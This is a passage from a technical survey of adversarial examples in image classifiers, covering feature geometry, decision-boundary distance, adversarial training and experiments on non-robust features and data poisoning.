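Distances in layers with different numbers of dimensions are hard to compare, so Pócoš and colleagues devised a second measure. They approximated an adversarial example's activations by a weighted average of training activations, averaged the corresponding training images with the same weights, and measured how far the resulting image was from images of each class. By this measure, adversarial examples moved closer to the wrong class gradually in the fully connected network and mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two.

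The results depended heavily on the type of attack. Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm or the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Even near the last hidden layer, their examples often had more neighbours from the correct class than from the wrong one, although the network misclassified them. This could not happen in a fully collapsed network, because the nearest class mean would determine the prediction. The claim that adversarial examples lie among the wrong class therefore describes PGD examples in collapsed networks well, but it does not hold for every attack on every network.

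Pócoš and colleagues also made noise images that the networks assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence, similar to the samples that Salvatore and colleagues used to measure perceptual manifolds. The features of these noise images were separate from those of real test images in every layer. The features of adversarial examples mixed with those of the test images, although less so in the last layers and least for PGD. A network can thus assign two inputs to the same wrong class even when they lie in quite different parts of feature space.

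### The direction of the shift

An untargeted attack only has to make the correct class less likely, so it is not obvious why the features should end up pointing toward the middle of another class. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, provide most of an explanation. Leaving aside the constant terms, the score of a wrong class $b$ exceeds that of the correct class $a$ by $(w_b - w_a)\cdot h$. If an attack changes the features by $\Delta h$, this difference changes by

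$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot \Delta h$$

Any part of $\Delta h$ perpendicular to $w_b - w_a$ has no effect on the difference between the two classes' scores, so the most efficient change is along $w_b - w_a$. The attacker controls only the pixels, but following the gradient approximates this change. When the correct class has by far the highest score, the gradient of the targeted loss with respect to the features is approximately $w_a - w_b$, and each attack step moves the features in the opposite direction as far as changes to the pixels allow.

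Roth and colleagues tested the prediction on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The attack moved the features much farther than random noise of about the same size did. It also moved them much farther along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors than noise did along any such difference.

In a collapsed network, this alignment would produce cluster leaping, because the weight difference is parallel to the line from the cat mean to the dog mean. Features that leave the cat mean in this direction cross the boundary halfway to the dog mean and reach it if they continue. In the ten-class simplex, they are within 0.2 radians of the dog mean's direction from about 84% to 126% of the way there. An attack can therefore land near the middle of the dog class without targeting it, as long as it moves features in the direction that separates dogs from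 cats and continues well past the boundary. Stopping short of the dog mean or overshooting it would also help explain why the group means differ in length.

The position of an ordinary PGD example's features matches the attack label, but their response to noise often reveals the original class. When Roth and colleagues added random noise to adversarial examples, the features tended to move back toward the original class. The probability of that class rose faster than that of any other, though it never became the highest. A statistical test based on this effect detected 99.1% of PGD examples for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 0.2% of clean images. A second classifier, trained on the same measurements, recovered the correct class for 92.7% of the attacked images. When the attacker optimised the perturbation to withstand the noise, detection fell to 71.4% and the corrected accuracy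 to 56%.

### Interference between features

Alignment with the weight difference describes how the features move but not why small pixel changes can move them so far. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute some of the vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one also partly activates others, which Stevinson and colleagues call interference. In a layer with two dimensions and ten classes, an attacker who wants the network to predict "car" instead of "truck" can get closer to that prediction by changing evidence for ships and horses.

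The first experiments used a toy problem in which the true class of a perturbed input can always be computed. Each input lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network must compress the input into $m$ dimensions before choosing a class. The theory predicts that the best attack from class $a$ to class $b$ changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $w_i\cdot(w_b - w_a)$. The perturbations that PGD found were close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When $m$ equalled $k$, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the true class.

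This mechanism could also explain why the same perturbation often fools several networks. In the toy problem, strong correlations in the training data made separately trained networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the data was uncorrelated, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks worked on another network.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. They compared each attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the interference pattern predicted from the final weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network is an extreme case, as it classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.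 Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the effective number of feature dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Neural collapse may explain why the correlation is so low at ten dimensions. In a regular simplex, a third class $c$ forms the same angle with $a$ as with $b$, so $w_c\cdot(w_b - w_a)$ is zero and the attack has no interference pattern to follow. A ten-class simplex fits in ten dimensions, and the class directions in these networks had an average absolute cosine of 0.12, close to the simplex value of 1/9. PGD nevertheless fooled the collapsed networks of Su and colleagues on every training image. Crowding among the class directions cannot explain this, although features in earlier layers may interfere with one another. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient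 for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Published accounts disagree about how far past the boundary adversarial examples lie. Roth and colleagues drew a straight line from each natural image to its adversarial version and found that the prediction changed, on average, 43% of the way along. They then used DeepFool, an attack designed to find the shortest route across a boundary, and measured an average $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary in input space of 0.37 from the adversarial examples and 0.27 from the natural images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, state that adversarial examples lie near decision boundaries in feature space, which makes them sensitive to small changes.

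Li and colleagues assumed this proximity rather than measuring it. They slid a dark square across each CIFAR-10 image and recorded, at each position, how evenly the network spread its probabilities over the classes. For most of the nine attacks they tried, covering part of an adversarial example produced more evenly spread probabilities than covering part of a clean image. But for PGD and three other iterated attacks, the results closely resembled those for clean images.

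Sensitivity to occlusion or noise is a different property from distance to the nearest boundary. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes natural images as close to a boundary in a few directions, which can be found with a gradient but almost never with random noise. An adversarial example may be farther from its nearest boundary but have the original class on many sides, so a random perturbation is more likely to change its predicted class than that of a natural image. When Roth and colleagues averaged the network's output over random directions, they found that adversarial examples occupied a cone-shaped region surrounded by the original class.

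Much of the remaining disagreement depends on when an attack stops. PGD with a fixed budget normally completes all its steps, even if the first one has already changed the class. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded all 20 steps of such attacks on a standard network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The number of newly misclassified images peaked sharply at the first step, and the loss continued to rise afterwards before levelling off. Most of the attack therefore pushed images deeper into a wrong class. The budget was 0.1 of the pixel range, about three times the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 images would probably take more steps to cross the boundary. Roth and colleagues' figures fit the same explanation. If the boundary is 43% of the way along the path, the part beyond it is 1.33 times as long as the part before it, close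 to the ratio of 1.37 between their two average distances.

Other attacks are designed to finish near the decision boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary toward the original image while keeping the prediction wrong. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Pócoš and colleagues used for their $\ell_2$ examples, penalises the length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.21, compared with 1.46 for PGD. This difference probably explains much of why the PGD examples had neighbours from the wrong class and the Carlini-Wagner examples often did not. However, the two attacks also use different norms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

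The stopping rule is only one cause. FGSM also uses its whole perturbation budget, but in a single step, and Li and colleagues found that occlusion affected its examples more than those of PGD. The attacker's objective matters as well. Yu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images to swap the probabilities of the correct class and a target class, an objective that did not reward making the network more confident than it had been about the original. The adversarial images needed about as few gradient steps as natural ones to reach another randomly chosen class. When the attack also required the images to keep their adversarial label under random noise, they ended up much deeper in the wrong class.

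Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the decision boundary moved closer to natural images as standard training progressed on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A distance such as 0.27 therefore describes a particular network at a particular stage of training.

An example can also be near a class boundary in pixel space but far from it in feature space. In the ten-class simplex, a feature vector of length 1 at 0.2 radians from the dog mean is at least 0.60 from the boundary between dogs and cats, while the dog mean itself is 0.75 from it. Measured in feature space, PGD examples in a collapsed network are therefore well inside the wrong class, although a small change to the pixels would move them back across the boundary. This contradicts the assumption of Li and colleagues for these examples, but not for examples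 from attacks that stop at the boundary.

### The model's own ruler

Training determines the features, the class means and the boundary, so all these distances are measured in a space the model learned. A collapsed network predicts the class with the nearest mean, so finding that a misclassified image lies nearest to the wrong mean only confirms the misclassification. The size and direction of the shift, and the layer at which it appears, add information about how the network processes the image. They do not establish the image's true label, since a cat image shifted close to the dog mean lies where a real photograph of a dog would also lie.

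In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed 51 statistics of each image that do not depend on the attacked network, such as the strength of fine detail and the directions of edges. Simple classifiers trained on these statistics distinguished adversarial from clean images with at least 97.8% accuracy when the type of attack was the same in training and testing. An adversarial example that shares a region of feature space with real dogs may therefore still be easy to distinguish from ordinary photographs, although detecting the tampering does not establish which animal the picture shows.

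Separating ambiguous inputs from clear ones requires either the rule behind the labels or human judgments. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses artificial pictures of curves, where the correct class depends on whether the curve crosses itself, so the true boundary is known. Of the pictures that the trained classifiers got wrong, 53% lay within a very small distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary pictures. These errors did not result from attacks, but they show how a known rule can identify ambiguous inputs.

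The length of a perturbation to a photograph is a poor predictor of what people see. In examples from an adversarially trained network, Paiton and colleagues show a ship that could be mistaken for a car at first glance after a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.12, and a horse that still clearly looks like a horse after a change of length 1.2.

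## Whether the mismatch persists after adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed cat images labeled "cat", so the network should learn to keep their features among those of other cat images. It can do this almost perfectly for the images it trains on, but only partly for new ones. Even in the most robust networks, attacks turn correct answers into wrong ones on about a fifth of CIFAR-10 test images.

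### Perturbed training images

Su and colleagues retrained the same two network designs adversarially on CIFAR-10, with the same number of epochs and attack settings. By the end, both networks classified every training image correctly, with or without a perturbation. The features of the clean images showed neural collapse, and so did those of the perturbed images, this time grouped by inherited label. The mean feature vector of the perturbed cat images pointed in the same direction as that of the clean cat images, and the perturbations no longer moved the features to another class.

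The perturbed images did spread more widely around their class means. Su and colleagues measured this spread with

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W\big)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall average, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The result is roughly the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. It approaches zero as the examples of each class converge on a single point. During adversarial training it fell for both kinds of image, but less far for the perturbed ones.

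Adversarial training updates the network only on perturbed images, and a network's features often collapse into tight class clusters on the data it fits. It is more surprising that clean images cluster most tightly, because the network never trains on them directly. They may do so because a clean image lies at the centre of the region the attack searches, while a perturbed image has moved toward the decision boundary.

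The clean and perturbed class means took time to align. Early in training, the networks were inaccurate on all images, and attacks barely moved the features away from the clean means. As the clean images began to form clusters, attacks became more successful and the angle between the two sets of means grew. It shrank again as the networks learned to resist the attacks. Su and colleagues also trained networks at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and attacked them all at 8/255. The perturbed features were closer to collapse in networks trained at larger budgets. The team found the same overall pattern on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but did not test larger networks or the full ImageNet.

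This result does not show that the inherited labels are correct. A network that fits all its training labels will place each perturbed image with its inherited class, and a network with enough capacity could also fit some wrong labels. The 100% accuracy also applies only to the attack used in training, and a stronger attack might still change the network's predictions for some of the images.

### Robustness without collapse

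Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a 2019 method that treats the perturbed image differently. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x), f(\bar{x})\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the clean image and $f(\bar{x})$ the list for the perturbed one. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes this second term largest. Su and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 6.

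Suppose a network gives a clean cat image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and an attack changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.11. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or 0.23, and multiplying it by the weight gives 1.36. Ordinary adversarial training would compare only the perturbed image with the label, for a loss of $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. TRADES applies the inherited label only to the clean image and penalizes differences between the network's probabilities for the clean and perturbed images.

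Training brought both terms of the loss close to zero, but the features did not collapse. The measures of collapse, which shrink as features collapse, were roughly ten times as large as after adversarial training for both clean and perturbed images, and the class means did not form a simplex. Su and colleagues conclude that collapse is not necessary for robustness.

Results on test images support this conclusion, although they come from other networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, lists a TRADES network at 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network, which has the same design, scores 44.04%. This gap does not prove that TRADES is better, because *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports 53.42% for ordinary adversarial training with early stopping, on a network of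 the same depth but twice the width. The two objectives can therefore reach similar robustness on test images, even though they produced very different feature geometry in Su and colleagues' experiments.

### Test images

The agreement between clean and perturbed features does not carry over to test images. The features of test images do not collapse even under standard training, and Su and colleagues found that they were further from collapse after adversarial training or TRADES. Robust accuracy was 100% on the training images but below 40% on the test images. Because the misclassified images were on the wrong side of a decision boundary, the average feature of all the perturbed cat images mixed features from several regions.

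Both methods also showed robust overfitting. In the final stage of adversarial training, robust test accuracy rose slightly again even though the class means of the test images moved further from a regular simplex. Su and colleagues regrouped perturbed images by attack label only for standard networks, so their results do not show whether a robust network's misclassified test images move to another class mean.

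The final layer's scores, known as logits, show a similar split between training and test images. An image's highest logit reflects how confident the network is in its prediction. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) tracked this value over 200 epochs. For most of adversarial training, it was low for most training images and high for only a few. Very late in training, it became high for nearly all of them, as it does early in standard training. For test images, many values remained low and only a few were high.

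### How many test images attacks still flip

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was a very wide convolutional network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of test images correctly when they were clean and 73.71% under attack, compared with 94.78% and 0% for a network with standard training. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, which can be lower than the AutoAttack result. The second network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its defence.

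For ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is half as large, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading RobustBench network classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure of 62.3% as the highest accuracy under attack among 21 robust networks, measured on a sample of 1,000 images. Attacks adapted to these networks could lower accuracy further in both cases.

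The difference between clean and robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly until someone attacks them.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct until attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.68% |

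The CIFAR-100 row describes the top network on the RobustBench list for that dataset, also from April 2026. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the latest methods.

An attack on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images makes the best network misclassify about 2,000 that it would otherwise get right. For these images, the mismatch with the inherited label persists by definition, because their features have crossed a decision boundary.

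These networks also differ from the ones in which Su and colleagues found collapse. A network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images probably does not fit every perturbed version of them, so the perfect agreement on training data may not occur in the networks that are most robust on test data.

### Where the flipped images land

How far an image's features are from the boundary depends on the gap between its two highest logits. If these are $s_a$ and $s_b$, the distance in feature space from the features to the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is

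$$\frac{s_a - s_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weight vectors of the two classes. The gap also determines the relative probabilities. With a gap of 5, the first class is about 148 times as probable as the second, but with a gap of 0.5 it is only 1.6 times as probable.

Seguin and colleagues measured these gaps in ResNet-18 networks. After standard training most gaps were large, but attacks still flipped every image. After adversarial training the most common gap was close to zero and few exceeded 5. Images with larger gaps were more likely to withstand an attack. Attacks on a robust network therefore mostly flip images that began near a boundary.

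The flipped images probably also end up nearer to the boundary than they would in a standard network. Adversarial training penalises large changes in the output, and an image that starts near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. Salvatore and colleagues' robust networks, whose perceptual manifolds had far fewer dimensions than those of standard networks, also had low confidence on ordinary photographs. But Seguin and colleagues did not measure how far past the boundary the flipped images went, so some may move most of the way to another class mean.

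They studied which classes the networks assigned to the images. For each true class, they averaged the logits of all correctly classified images and ranked the other classes by their average logit. Most misclassified images, clean or attacked, were assigned to classes near the top of this ranking. For example, if photographs of cats usually give "dog" the second-highest logit, a misclassified cat will most often be labeled "dog". Robust networks spread their errors over slightly more classes than standard ones did.

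A robust network's pattern of errors shows which classes it treats as similar, but doesn't establish that the flipped cats look somewhat like dogs. Standard networks make errors in nearly the same pattern, even on images whose perturbations mean nothing to people. Robust networks can also differ from people in which classes they treat as similar, as Reznik and colleagues found with generated images.

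Different robust networks tend to have low confidence on the same images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by each network's confidence and counted the images whose ranks differed between two networks by more than half the length of the ranking. About 1.1% of images differed this much between two robust networks, compared with 11.8% between a robust network and a standard one. Robust networks were most confident on images of objects against plain backgrounds. Since low confidence is associated with vulnerability to attack, attacks probably change the predicted labels of many of the same images in each robust network.

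All these measurements come from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The robust CIFAR-10 networks classified 74.0% of clean test images and 41.5% of attacked ones correctly, far below the current best. The images that still fool the strongest networks may give different results.

### Features shared between classes

A robust network's uncertainty between similar classes may be useful. Cars and trucks both have wheels, and a network that detects wheels can rule out cats and frogs even if it can't tell a car from a truck. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) calls such shared evidence cross-class features and argues that losing it causes robust overfitting.

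They measured it by splitting each class score into the contributions of the individual features. For an image $x$ of class $i$ with features $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the contributions are

$$A_i(x) = \big(h_1 w_{i,1},\; h_2 w_{i,2},\; \dots,\; h_n w_{i,n}\big)$$

They averaged these lists over the attacked test images of each class, then computed the cosine similarity for every pair of classes. Suppose a network has three features, which respond to wheels, a car roof and a cargo box. If they contribute (2, 1, 0) to the "car" score of a typical car and (2, 0, 1) to the "truck" score of a typical truck, the similarity is 0.8. If the network then relies less on wheels, with contributions of (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), the similarity falls to 0.06.

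The overall measure adds up the positive similarities, and its maximum is 90 because ten classes form 90 ordered pairs. Wei and colleagues tracked it through 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant. The table shows the measure at three stages, with robust test accuracy in brackets.

| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
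| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At a budget of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes rose from 0.19 to 0.28 and then fell to 0.10. Robust accuracy peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. With larger budgets, the network initially learned fewer shared features, and both similarity and robust accuracy fell less afterwards. At 2/255, there was little robust overfitting, and the shared features barely changed between the best and last epochs.

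Wei and colleagues blame the one-hot target. Wheels raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, but the target probability for "truck" is 0. Early in training, the loss this adds is small compared with the reduction from using wheels to tell vehicles from animals. Later, when the loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and instead relying on features of a single class and memorising the training images. The remaining features are less reliable on new images under attack. If this is right, a one-hot target can do harm even when its label is correct, so a benefit from soft targets would not by itself prove that the inherited labels are wrong.

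A mathematical model with three classes supports part of the argument. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the classes that have it and is zero in the others. The network gives all class-specific features a weight $w_1$ and all shared features a weight $w_2$. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, adversarial training at budget $\epsilon$ leads to

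$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right\}$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the weight on shared features reaches zero at a budget of about 0.36, while the weight on class-specific features stays positive up to 0.5. But the shared features would still help at a budget of 0.4. Weighting both kinds equally, instead of using only the class-specific features, would raise from 66% to 71% the probability that an attacked example scores higher for its true class than for a given rival.

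The model explains why a loss function might discourage useful features, but it does not explain overfitting. It averages the loss over the whole distribution instead of a limited training set, so it has no gap between training and test accuracy. It also describes only the end point of training, not a rise and fall along the way.

The measurements also show that robustness depends on more than shared features. At all three budgets in the table, the final network used far fewer shared features than the network at epoch 10, yet its robust accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Wei and colleagues found the same fall in shared features from the best epoch to the last on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and in a small vision transformer. Robustness fell over the same period, but they did not remove shared features to test whether this would reduce robustness.

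## Training on adversarial examples with the attack's label

Adversarial training keeps the label "cat" on a perturbed image of a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead labeled each perturbed image with the class the attack aimed at, then trained a new network on these images. Almost every label in this training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

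### The experiment step by step

Ilyas and colleagues began with a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD against this network, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, shifts each value by about 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the images looked almost the same as before. They replaced each original label with the target class and trained a new network from scratch on the relabeled images. They then tested it on the unmodified test set with the correct labels.

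With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 43.7% when the targets followed a fixed cyclic rule, which moves each class toward the next one in the list, such as cats toward deer and dogs toward frogs. On nine broad categories of ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for cyclic ones.

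The cyclic rule is the harder test. With random targets, the images labeled "deer" show all ten classes in about equal numbers, so the visible content gives no information about the label. A perturbation can then add a faint visible cue that predicts the label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attack can change by only 0.1. The attack cannot reverse the feature, but it can shift it slightly toward the target class. A network could learn from this shift because random labels have removed every other correlation.

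Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with the ten outputs of a robust linear model. A linear classifier trained on only these outputs for the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. This is a lower bound on the effect, since more complex robust features may leak in the same way. When trained on the cyclic images, the classifier reached 6.81%, worse than guessing.

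Under the cyclic rule, every image labeled "deer" is a picture of a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would fit its training data but label every test cat a deer, so its test accuracy would be close to zero. Even if the perturbation makes the image look slightly more like a deer, the visible features of the cat remain stronger. The 43.7% test accuracy must therefore come mostly from patterns that the perturbation could reverse.

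In a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead. The new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, but it was 65.5% when they shifted the test labels by one class, so that "deer" counted as the right answer for a cat. The network had learned from the pictures rather than from the perturbations.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with a set of definitions for two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

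$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$.

The earlier toy problem contains both robust and non-robust features. Its strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.9, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 lowers this to 0.6, so the feature is robust. The average of the 1,000 weak features equals $0.1y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. Scaled to variance 1, the average has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attack lowers this to −0.95, so it is non-robust. The weak average predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the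 time, compared with 90% for the strong feature. Standard training therefore favors the weak average, because it rewards only accuracy.

Training on relabelled adversarial examples works in this problem too. If an attacker shifts the weak features of every example to the opposite class and reverses its label, the strong feature disagrees with the new label 90% of the time, but the weak average agrees with it 99.9% of the time. The best possible classifier for this altered data would still classify about 99.8% of ordinary examples correctly.

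*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) points out a weakness in the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same values on all real data and differs only just outside it. Every dataset then has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset from knowing that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their definition includes the sum of a robust, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one. They reply that an attack on such a feature would have changed only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabeled images would then have failed on ordinary ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the definition.

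### The same images under both labels

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) compared inherited and attack labels on the same perturbed images. They were studying data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to harm the networks trained on it. They perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images using 250 steps of untargeted PGD against a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, with a budget of 8/255. Then they trained new ResNet-18 networks on the perturbed images.

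| Training images | Labels | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | Original | 94.56% |
| Random noise, same budget | Inherited | 90.52% |
| Adversarial | Inherited | 6.25% |
| Adversarial | Attack | 78.98% |

Four other network designs reached 74% to 79% when trained with the attack's labels. The result for random noise shows that moving images away from the natural data does little harm by itself.

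When the perturbed images kept their original labels, the new network fitted 99.99% of them in training but classified only 6.16% of the unperturbed originals correctly. If the attack adds a cat pattern to a picture of a dog and the label remains "dog", the network learns to associate the cat pattern with "dog" and then classifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the new network's errors on clean images closely followed the changes the attack had made to the first network's predictions.

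Nakkiran had predicted this kind of poisoning two years earlier from the cyclic experiment alone. If a network learns to recognise deer from cat images perturbed toward "deer" and labeled "deer", it should learn to call deer "cat" from the same images labeled "cat". The 43.7% accuracy would then be the share of test images that receive the preceding class's label.

The 6.25% figure isn't evidence against inherited labels in adversarial training, because Fowl and colleagues computed their perturbations only once. Each pattern stayed attached to the same wrong label throughout training. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against the current network, so the network can't rely on any fixed pattern. When Fowl and colleagues applied adversarial training to images that were already perturbed toward fixed target classes and kept their inherited labels, accuracy on ordinary test images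 rose to 83.01%.

Fowl and colleagues also removed a whole class from the relabeled data. The attack perturbed each image toward the class three places along the list, so airplanes went toward "cat", cats toward "frog" and frogs toward "truck". Each image received its target as its label. The researchers then deleted every picture of a cat, which left perturbed airplanes as the only images labeled "cat". The network trained on this data still recognised ordinary test images of cats.

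The network trained without the cat pictures could not recognise frogs, although its training set still contained thousands of pictures of them. Those pictures were labelled "truck", and only the deleted cat pictures had been labelled "frog". The network tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, so it had also learned from the visible content. A perturbation can therefore replace real examples of a class, but it does not stop a network from using the rest of the picture.

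### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no pattern that a new network can use. He suspected that PGD moves an image partly along real features of the target class. To make a network classify a dog as an airplane, for example, the attack might make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. He wanted an attack that avoided such features and exploited only one network's peculiarities.

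He trained ten more networks, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, of the same design as the attacked network $f$ but from different random starting points. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a target $t$, his attack minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ toward the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the original class. With a budget of 8/255, the attack still fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images. But a newly trained network assigned the target class to only 0.8% of the attack's adversarial examples, compared with 52.1% of those from ordinary PGD.

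Nakkiran then repeated the cyclic experiment. The table also includes the results of Ilyas and colleagues. "Shifted" accuracy counts the next class in the list as correct, so it measures how much a network learned from the visible content.

| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
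| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, $\ell_2$ | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, $\ell_2$ | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned almost nothing about the target classes. The second term of the loss may exaggerate this result, since it can also add patterns of the original class, which would strengthen the visible content. Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD were also weaker than those of the original experiment, and with the $\ell_\infty$ budget the network learned more from the pictures than from the perturbations. He used different budgets and ten attack steps instead of 100, so the strength of the effect seems to depend on the details of the attack.

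He also built a problem in which adversarial examples arise without any fragile pattern in the data. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule for telling the two kinds apart would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels.

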